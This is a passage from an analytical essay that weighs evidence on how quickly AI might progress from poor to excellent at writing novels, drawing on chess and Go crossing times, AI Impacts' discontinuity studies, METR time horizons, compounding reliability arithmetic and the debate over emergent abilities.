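AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* applied this method to the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard hardware. It found no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump was one of four years in 2008, when the association moved some programs to a faster computer just as a strong new version of the program Rybka appeared. Other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also rose sharply at that time, so the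 new program probably caused part of the jump. The list leaves out Deep Blue, which ran only on IBM's own machine, but even if Deep Blue was several years ahead of the programs on sale, its lead would fall short of ten years.

Jumps were more common elsewhere. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and 15 had a large jump. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. Nuclear weapons, for instance, amounted to about 7,000 years of progress in the energy explosives release per unit of weight, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, amounted to 2,085 years of progress in the speed of sending a message across the ocean.

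These figures overstate how often technology jumps, because the researchers deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. They call the result a loose upper bound. Jumps were more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships (13 of 16), than in trends that came closer to measuring a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day (two of six). Six trends are very few, but the difference makes sense, because an inventor can push one feature to an extreme more easily than make the whole product much better. The quality of a book is closer to the second kind of measure.

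The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher draws through the earlier points. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, was a jump of around 400 years in ship size if size had been growing exponentially. If growth had been hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate was itself rising, the jump was only 11 or 13 years. Steady progress can also look like a jump on an unsuitable measure. In the table above, the program's score rises by four percentage points between 15 and 10 years before equality, and by almost 14 in the next five years. If the score had been expected to keep rising in a straight line, those 14 points would count as 17 years of progress in five, a 12-year jump, even though the program's rating gained 250 points in both periods. Claims that AI has jumped should therefore be checked to see whether the measure has this S-shape.

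AI Impacts found that AlexNet, the best image recognition program of 2012, improved accuracy by less than ten years of progress at the previous rate would have. This is weak evidence, because the researchers estimated that rate from only two years of earlier competition results.

### How wide is the human range?

If AI progresses without jumps, it can cross the human range quickly only if that range is narrow, which is premise 4. Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of this premise. In his essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he describes the everyday picture of intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. In his own picture, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the low end of a line that extends far beyond them. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* explains that people infer from this picture that AI progress around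 the human level will seem very fast.

AI Impacts then collected the times that machines had actually taken, and an independent project, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, added further cases.

| Task | Start of the crossing | Machines at or above top human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 |
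| Poker (limit Texas hold 'em) | 1997, from above average | 2015 | 18 |
| Image recognition (ImageNet) | 2013 | 2017 | 4 |

The chess figure comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). It starts from Moravec's unsourced rating of 800, about the level of a human beginner, for a 1957 program. Another graph, also unsourced, puts a machine above 1000 in around 1950. The end point is better supported. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, when the best human rating was Kasparov's 2851. If the end point were Deep Blue's victory instead, the crossing would have taken 40 years. Either way, chess lacks the long stretch of incompetence below the human range that the argument predicts. Programs played at about a beginner's level almost as soon as they could play a complete game, and then improved slowly within the human range.

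*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses for the early years, including those of David Fotland, who wrote a leading Go program, because programs of that time seldom entered tournaments and so had no ratings. The end of the crossing is much better documented. AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and by October a newer version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten him. Although the crossing was long, its end still came as a surprise. It came about twenty years after the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times*, in 1997, that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go.

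Progress in Go also depended less on computing power than progress in chess did. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explains 49% of the variation in Go ratings, against 88% in chess, which leaves more room for new methods. One of these, Monte Carlo tree search, made programs much stronger from 2006. It judges a position by playing out many possible continuations and counting the wins. AlphaGo also used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov. So even in games where machines take a long time to go from beginner to champion, the last stage can be fast when someone combines a better method with a much larger computing budget.

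The figure for StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time, is little more than a guess. Korzekwa (2020) gives 21 years, although his start and end dates are 20 years apart. He based the start date, which is for the original game, on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The end date is when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional at the sequel who had finished about thirteenth on that year's circuit. How strong the program is compared with people also depends on whether it may give commands faster than a person can.

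ImageNet appears to support Yudkowsky only because of how the project defined its levels. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that programs must sort into a thousand categories. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* took 5.1% as the human error rate, called a program a beginner when it made about twice as many errors, and called it superhuman when it made half as many. This range is based on a single human score and doesn't measure how widely people differ, whereas the chess range runs from a novice to the best player in history. The project also estimated that programs took 14 years, from 2005 to 2019, to go from beginner to average at summarising text, the task on its list closest to writing. But the beginner programs picked out existing sentences while the average ones composed new sentences, so the estimate covers two different tasks.

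Together, the cases are hard to reconcile with the claim that the human range is always narrow. In chess, the range from 800 to 2882 covers 2,082 points. At 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, that is a factor of about 400 million, or about 29 doublings. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that he was writing about general intelligence, not skill at one game, but that leaves premise 4 without support from the tasks for which anyone has measured the range.

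### Why the range might be so wide

Scott Alexander, whose Slate Star Codex essay reported Grace's findings, had believed Yudkowsky's picture and tried to explain why the data looked so different. Grace suggested one possible explanation, that people carry different loads of slightly harmful mutations, which could spread human ability over a wide range below the best that a human brain can do. Alexander accepted that this might explain why people differ, but not why their differences are large compared with the gap between a person and a mouse.

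Alexander then considered whether the brain is poorly suited to chess. He imagined a child whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages a couple of operations a second however fast the computer is. Chess beginners may likewise use a tiny part of the brain's power, and masters may have found a way to use much more. If so, the range from beginner to master should be wide for unnatural tasks and narrow for tasks the brain evolved to do. He doubted this because driving uses evolved abilities such as recognising objects and steering around them, yet machines seemed to be making slow progress there too. It is unclear which kind of task writing a novel is. Talking and telling stories come naturally to people, but keeping a plot consistent over 400 pages may be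 as artificial as chess.

Another possibility is that machines spend little time at a human level in any single ability. They may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that only the average falls within the human range. Chess offers some support. For years after 1997, people could still find positions that computers misjudged, and teams of a human and a computer could beat either alone. Alexander still found it odd that the average so often fell within the human range. If this explanation holds for books, a machine could write better sentences than most novelists and still produce a worse novel, and readers' overall judgments of the novel would not show which of the machine's abilities were above human level and which were below.

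Last, he suggested that Yudkowsky's picture is wrong and that the distance between ordinary people and Einstein really is enormous. For evidence, he looked at brain sizes. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have 275 to 500. The men's range of 450 is only somewhat less than the gap of 550 between the smallest man's brain and the largest chimpanzee's. He also compared a measure of brain size relative to body size, which is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (five against two).

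Felten and his critics had the same difficulty with chess ratings. A range is narrow or wide only on some scale, and Yudkowsky's line has no units. The useful unit for a forecast is doublings of capacity, but brain sizes do not directly show how many doublings the range spans. AI Impacts very roughly estimated that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 Elo points at chess, compared with 30 to 60 for doubling a chess program's hardware. If so, the methods people use improve with size much faster than those of chess programs, and a machine that used methods like people's could cover the whole chess range in about seven doublings instead of 29 or more. The estimate is too rough to support a forecast, but it shows that the width of the range depends on the machine's method as well as on the humans being compared.

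Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for gradual progress on different grounds in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of a highly intelligent machine first, and that version will already change the world. Yudkowsky discussed the essay passage by passage, and he and Christiano then continued the discussion as a debate. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three, according to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so the disagreement is less stark than it looks.

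Christiano's principle is very plausible about the order in which systems arrive, but it doesn't specify how far apart they arrive. In Go, a slightly worse system did come first, but only a few months passed between AlphaGo's first win over a professional and its defeat of Lee Sedol. The principle is more reassuring when the worse version is itself useful, because people will then develop, sell and notice it. This seems true of novels, since a machine that wrote slightly less well than the best authors would still write better than most published ones. If he is right, publishers would have to deal with competent machine novels before anyone had a great one, though perhaps only a year or two before.

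### Whether general models cross faster

The crossing times in the table come from programs built for a single task, mostly while computing power grew far more slowly than it does today. Computing power for chess grew by 38% a year, while the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, 29 doublings would take a little over 12 years, and the seven doublings of the brain-based estimate would take three. So even if Premise 4 is false, as chess suggests, machines could still cross the human range quickly. Nobody has measured how many doublings separate a poor novelist from a great one, however, so neither figure is a forecast for writing.

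Competitive programming gives a better idea of what a general model can do, because the contest site Codeforces rates human contestants at every level on a scale much like Elo. OpenAI has estimated its models' ratings on this scale by having them attempt problems from past contests. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) rated GPT-4 at 392, below 95% of contestants. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was rated 808, in the 11th percentile. The reasoning model o1 reached 1673 later that year, in the 89th percentile, and o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024, reached 2724, in the 99.8th. The models had gained more than 2,300 points in 21 months, while chess programs took about half a century to gain as much.

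Codeforces ratings extend higher than human chess ratings. The best contestants were rated near 4,000, so o3 had passed almost everyone but was still far from the champion. A given rating lead predicts roughly the same score on both scales, but a point on one need not represent the same amount of skill as a point on the other. OpenAI also tested its own models, under conditions that differ from those a person faces in a live contest. Even if its ratings were several hundred points too high, the crossing would still have been many times faster than in chess.

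Growth in training compute cannot explain all of this, since fivefold a year gives only about four doublings in 21 months. Most of the rise came after OpenAI began to train models to reason at length before answering, with rewards for correct solutions. By AI Impacts' method, the step from GPT-4o to o1 was a jump of about two years relative to the slow rise from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, but a trend based on two points is unreliable. Training with these rewards depends on automatic checking, which is possible for programming but not for fiction, so the speed of the crossing in programming is a poor guide to how fast general models will improve at writing novels.

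## Why small gains in reliability make long tasks possible

A programmer in an online contest has a few hours at most, while a novelist may work on one book for months. Length itself is an obstacle, because a machine that does each part of a task well can still fail at the whole. A small change in per-step reliability, the chance that the machine gets one part right, makes a very large difference to the length of task it can finish.

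Suppose a task has *n* steps, all of which must succeed, and a machine gets each one right with probability *p*, whatever happens at the others. Its chance of completing the task is:

success = *p*ⁿ

Setting this to one half and solving for *n* gives the length at which the machine has even odds:

*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

A machine that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% the figure is 693 steps, and at 99.99% it is 6,931. The three machines would look almost equally good on a test of single steps, yet the last can finish tasks a hundred times as long as the first can. When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the tasks a machine can finish.

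Suppose a book of 100,000 words is made up of 200 passages of 500 words, and one bad passage is enough to ruin it. A machine with a 90% chance of getting each passage right has less than one chance in a billion of producing a sound book. At 99% the chance is 13%, and at 99.9% it is 82%. The table shows how the chance changes as the error rate repeatedly halves.

| Share of passages that fail | Chance of a sound book |
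|---|---|
| 10% | under one in a billion |
| 5% | 0.004% |
| 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 1.25% | 8% |
| 0.63% | 29% |
| 0.31% | 53% |
| 0.16% | 73% |

If errors halved once a year, a publisher would notice no improvement in the first two years. Over the next three, the machine would go from one sound book in 160 to more than one in two. It would improve this quickly at whole books without any jump in the quality of the passages. This doesn't depend on premise 4, that the human range is narrow, which the chess evidence did little to support. But the yearly halving is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much capacity it takes to halve the errors in a passage of fiction.

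### The same formula as an objection

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, used this formula to argue that language models have no future. If each token a model writes has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun granted that training can reduce *e*, but he held that only a different design would remove the problem.

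The blog post *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but questions its two assumptions, that errors are independent and that a model cannot recover from them. Even if both hold, the argument rules out only answers of unlimited length. A 100,000-word book has about 130,000 tokens, so a model has at least even odds of finishing one without a fatal error if it makes no more than one such error per 190,000 tokens or so. This is less demanding than it sounds, because it is equivalent to getting 99.65% of the passages right and most word choices are harmless.

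*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) draws an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. A machine that gets each step right 50% of the time has even odds of finishing a one-step task. To have even odds on tasks of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, it needs per-step reliability of 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. Each doubling in length takes a smaller gain in reliability than the last, so someone who tested only single steps would think progress was running out while the length of task the machine could finish was growing exponentially.

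### A long task with nothing hard in it

Sinha and colleagues then tested models on a task whose only difficulty was its length. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not have reached that failure rate until turn 69.

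The models did worse than the formula predicted because their reliability fell as they went on. Sinha and colleagues considered whether this was because the record of earlier turns grew longer or because a model's mistakes led it to make more. To test the two explanations separately, they rewrote the record to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a faultless record, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, and it fell further as they planted more errors. Much larger models could handle the length, but errors in the record still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that because models are trained to produce the likeliest continuation of a text, they tend to follow a record full of errors with another error. If the same happens in fiction, a weak third chapter will make the fourth weaker, and a machine's reliability on the opening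 pages will overstate its chance of finishing a good book.

Models trained to reason before they answer did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could take in a single reply. Without it, even very large models managed no more than six. With reasoning, and with a required success rate of 80%, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, GPT-5's per-step reliability was 99.99% and Gemini's was 99.81%, so a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point led to an eighteenfold difference in the number of steps.

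Adding numbers is very different from writing, and Sinha and colleagues call success at their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Their scoring also gave no credit for correcting mistakes, which is much of what a writer does.

### Measuring length in working hours

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures task length by the time a skilled person needs. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR now uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. For most of them, METR paid professionals to work against the clock and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model attempts each task several times, and a program passes or fails every attempt. METR then fits a curve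 to the results:

success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the model runs, since models usually finish much faster than people.

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about a second. Later models have done far better:

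| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |

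The first three rows come from the January release of METR (2026). The others come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October 2026. Between January and October, METR corrected a mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to a quarter, so the GPT-5 figure may be somewhat high. In the January release, the horizon's doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

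In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It had added no other model by early October. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.6 is about twice the length of the longest task.

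The readings were uncertain well before they reached that ceiling. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered for most of 2025. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample. In a note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 using only the tasks that METR keeps private, and it dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. When he instead counted all the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now better, because the fitted curve could drop more steeply. The rise from a second to several hours is therefore much better established than any single reading.

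Work that people cannot easily check needs a success rate above 50%, and horizons are far shorter at higher success rates. Metavert gives 80% horizons of about 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The 50% horizon more than doubled between the two models, while the 80% horizon rose by less than half, though the intervals are too wide to conclude much from the difference. Barry's altered record nearly doubled the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6, to over two hours, because a few careless failures on easy tasks had lowered the original figure.

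### Do AI agents have a half-life?

METR's curve describes how success falls as tasks get longer. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed an explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need for the task fitted the data about as well as METR's curve. This is the *p*ⁿ model with very small steps, and it makes the 50% horizon a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

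On this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, machines reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after they reach 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits the model fairly well, with an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6 the ratio is about a tenth, which is hard to reconcile with a constant failure rate.

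Human results did not fit a constant failure rate either. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would give them about 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he gave up the constant rate for machines too. A new analysis had persuaded him that an agent's chance of failing in the next minute falls as it gets further into a task, and that this chance falls faster for people.

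That would be good news for very long tasks, but METR's curves cannot establish it. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task without failing, but only a 10% chance for a hard one. Average success is then 50% on one-hour tasks and 41% on two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant failure rate across all tasks would give 25%. Agents seem to fail less often as they go on, even though the failure rate within each task is constant. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that curves of METR's type can never rule out even a failure rate that rises during a task.

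Zhao therefore compared repeated runs of the same task. The more often two runs agree, the more of the curve's shape comes from differences between tasks. None of the main analyses clearly showed a declining failure rate. In METR's older data, the rate seemed to rise for the five strongest models, but only under assumptions that the data cannot confirm. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. A rising rate could mean that mistakes lead to more mistakes, as in the adding experiment, or that difficulty for a machine grows faster than human working time. Both explanations are compatible with Ord's later view that agents do better beyond their 50% horizon than a half-life predicts, because easier tasks can keep the average success rate up even if the risk of failure rises within each task.

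### From 16 hours to a novel

Suppose a novel takes 1,000 hours, which is about six months of full-time work, or five hours for each of the 200 passages. Going from 16 hours to 1,000 requires about six doublings of the horizon. These would take two years at four months each, roughly the pace since 2023, or three and a half years at seven months each, the pace since 2019. Counting from May 2026, a machine would have even odds of completing a novel-length task in mid-2028 or late 2029. An 80% chance would take longer. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 70 minutes at that level of reliability, almost ten doublings short of 1,000 hours, so the date would be 2029 at the faster pace and 2031 at the slower.

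If the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model, a machine with a 16-hour horizon gets 81% of five-hour passages right, and one with a 1,000-hour horizon gets 99.65% right. The extrapolation therefore implies that machines will cut their failure rate per passage by a factor of more than fifty within a few years.

This arithmetic applies a trend in software to fiction. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them, whereas readers judge a novel as a whole. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when the scoring covers overall quality as well as what a program can check.

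METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also estimates horizons for other kinds of work, using nine benchmarks, none of them in creative writing. Horizons for mathematics and science questions were similar to those for software. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they grew at a similar pace. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. If the horizon for fiction is 50 times shorter than for software, the wait grows by two to three years. If it doubles as slowly as Tesla's, six doublings take ten years.

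Better evidence about ordinary writing and office work suggests a slower pace. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) had experienced workers judge how well models did more than 6,000 text-based tasks from American occupations. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Assuming a constant failure rate, that is a half-life of about three hours, doubling about every two and a half years, which puts a 1,000-hour task about twenty years away. Two rounded percentages can't support a precise date, but they show how much the two-year forecast depends on assuming that writing will improve as fast as software work. The gap between two years and twenty is far larger than any uncertainty in METR's own trend.

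Difficulty also doesn't rise by the same amount each time the human time for a task doubles. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for models than two-minute tasks. A model could therefore go from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 hours, difficulty may rise steeply, or it may level off again, in which case a novel would be little harder for a machine than a novella.

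In a note for METR (2026), Kwa calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". All of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. None of the tasks has a person giving the model feedback along the way, so we couldn't tell from a 1,000-hour horizon whether the model could write a book alone or only with an editor's notes.

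### How a book differs from a chain of steps

Real failures cluster, whereas in the *p*ⁿ model they occur at random. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. For the same average reliability, clustering can make a whole book more likely to succeed. Suppose nine in ten of a machine's books have no bad passages, and a tenth of the passages in the remaining books are bad. The machine gets 99% of passages right on average, and 90% of its books are sound, compared with 13% if the same failures were spread at random across all its books. But a machine that can never write a convincing quarrel will fail at every book that needs one, however high its average.

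Revision improves the odds much more, even if first drafts get no better. In LeCun's argument, every error is final, but a writer can go back and fix errors. If a machine spoils 10% of passages in its first draft and a check then finds and repairs nine in ten of them, 1% of passages are still spoiled, and the chance of a sound book rises from almost nothing to 13%. A second check that is equally good and doesn't miss the same faults leaves 0.1% spoiled and raises the chance to 82%.

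Agents already recover from their own errors when they write software. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes. They also found that agents struggled in settings without clear feedback, such as fiction. A machine writing a novel has to notice for itself that a chapter is dull, and whatever led it to write the chapter may also lead it to approve the chapter on rereading. In the adding experiment, asking models to check their own answers did not completely stop old errors from causing new ones.

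Readers also forgive some bad passages. If a book can still succeed with five bad passages out of 200, a machine that gets 95% of passages right succeeds 6% of the time. At 97.5% it succeeds 62% of the time, and at 98.75% it succeeds 96% of the time. The machine needs much less reliability than it would if a single bad passage were fatal, so it succeeds sooner. Readers' tolerance would also make the change from regular failure to regular success faster, because that change takes only two halvings of the error rate.

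The model overestimates the chance of success, because a novel can fail even if every passage is good. Two hundred well-written passages may tell a story that never develops. We could count a passage as right only if it also serves the whole book, but *p* would then be lower, and we couldn't measure it until the book was finished.

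## Why tests and forecasters register the progress late

Many AI benchmarks give credit only when the whole answer is right. A model can therefore improve for years while its score stays near zero, just as a machine can write better and better passages and still fail whenever it attempts a whole book. If the right answer is ten tokens long, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time gets the whole answer right only 11% of the time. At 99% per token, it gets the whole answer right 90% of the time.

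| Tokens right | Wrong tokens in an average answer | Answers fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 60% removes one wrong token from the average ten-token answer, and so does raising it from 80% to 90%. But the first improvement raises the share of fully correct answers by half a percentage point, and the second raises it by 24 points. A small test may not show the first improvement at all. At 60% per token, a model answers about six questions in a thousand correctly, so it is slightly more likely than not to score zero on a test of 100 questions. Whoever set the test would probably conclude that the model cannot do the task.

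### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of abilities that larger language models had and smaller ones lacked. They called them emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, as GPT-3 models grew, their scores on three-digit addition and subtraction stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

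Word in Context is a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance. Its developers suspected the model's design or the way they had trained it, and suggested building a model that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the training compute. PaLM scored above chance, which showed that GPT-3 had lacked capacity and that the method could work. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, training compute increases eightfold in about 16 months.

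If abilities do emerge like this, machines could learn to write well in a true jump, and forecasters would have no warning. The four premises of the argument from chess to the book do not imply such a jump.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring had created most of these jumps. They started from the well-established finding that larger models predict text better in a smooth and regular way. In their simple model, a language model with *N* parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) gets a single token right with probability:

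*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α)

Here *c* is a positive constant and α is a negative one, so *p* rises smoothly towards 1 as *N* grows. If an answer has *L* tokens and all must be right, the score is about *p*ᴸ, which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. If the score is the number of wrong tokens, it is about *L*(1 − *p*), which falls smoothly. The formula *p*ᴸ assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that this is false, but they found that the resulting curves closely resemble the published ones.

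Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the idea on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the longer answers showed the familiar jump. The jump disappeared when the researchers rescored the same answers by how many tokens needed correcting. They also repeated the all-or-nothing scoring with many more questions, and even the smallest model did better than chance. It had scored zero before because the test was too short to detect rare successes.

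Wei and colleagues had foreseen part of this criticism. They granted that scoring without partial credit could hide gradual improvement, but pointed out that jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions, which have no partly right answers. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. A model that gives the right option a probability of 30% and a wrong one 31% gets no credit, but it gets full marks if two points shift from the wrong option to the right one. The Brier score avoids this threshold by adding up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. When Schaeffer and colleagues used it to score LaMDA models on tasks where their performance had seemed to jump, the jumps disappeared.

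More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, so the pattern can't be explained by other rules being rare. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image programs by choosing a strict enough measure, although nobody had reported such jumps there before.

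Later experiments found some jumps that remain even when performance is measured with a smooth score. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. They tested models at intermediate stages of training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and scored them by accuracy, by the probability of the right answer and by the Brier score. All three measures began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level.

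A language model processes text in a stack of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that requires a minimum number of layers at each level of difficulty, so a model one layer short fails under any scoring rule. But real models have many layers, and a model that writes out its intermediate steps runs through all of them again for each token, so a shortage of layers need not stop it for long. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes under continuous measures, but in very small models.

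*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, describes a reanalysis of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues had described. But the survey also reports an experiment in which models' MMLU results still fell into separate clusters under a smooth score, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness as contested. The evidence suggests that scoring explains most, but not all, of the reported jumps.

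Researchers disagree partly about what "emergence" means. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains that Schaeffer and colleagues treat unpredictability as the mark of emergence, whereas Du and colleagues call an ability emergent if models with a low loss have it and models with a high loss lack it. An ability could be emergent in Du's sense and still be predictable, because loss falls regularly as training compute grows. But forecasters would need to know in advance the loss at which the ability appears, and so far researchers have found it by watching models cross it. On six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that loss was already falling in small models whose scores were still flat, but they could not tell from this when the scores would rise.

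*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a model's reported score as the probability that the quality of its work exceeds a pass mark. An editor applies such a mark when she accepts or rejects a manuscript. Suppose the quality of a machine's manuscripts follows a bell curve whose average is three standard deviations below what she will accept. She accepts one manuscript in 740. If the average rises by one standard deviation, she accepts one in 44; after a second equal rise, one in six; and after a third, half of them. The first rise in quality is as large as the third, but it adds only about 2 percentage points to her acceptance rate, while the third adds about 34.

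### Benchmarks made of what models get wrong

Researchers usually build a new benchmark when models have nearly mastered an old one, and they fill it with problems that current models get wrong. TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, uses questions chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong, and according to Wei and colleagues no GPT-3 model of any size did better than chance on it.

Choosing problems this way guarantees a low first score. Suppose a model can solve half of a large pool of problems, and the test makers keep only the other half, so the model starts at zero. When it can solve 60% of the pool, it scores 20% on the test, and when it can solve 90%, it scores 80%. The zero came from how the makers chose the problems, so it is a poor guide to how long the model will take to solve them.

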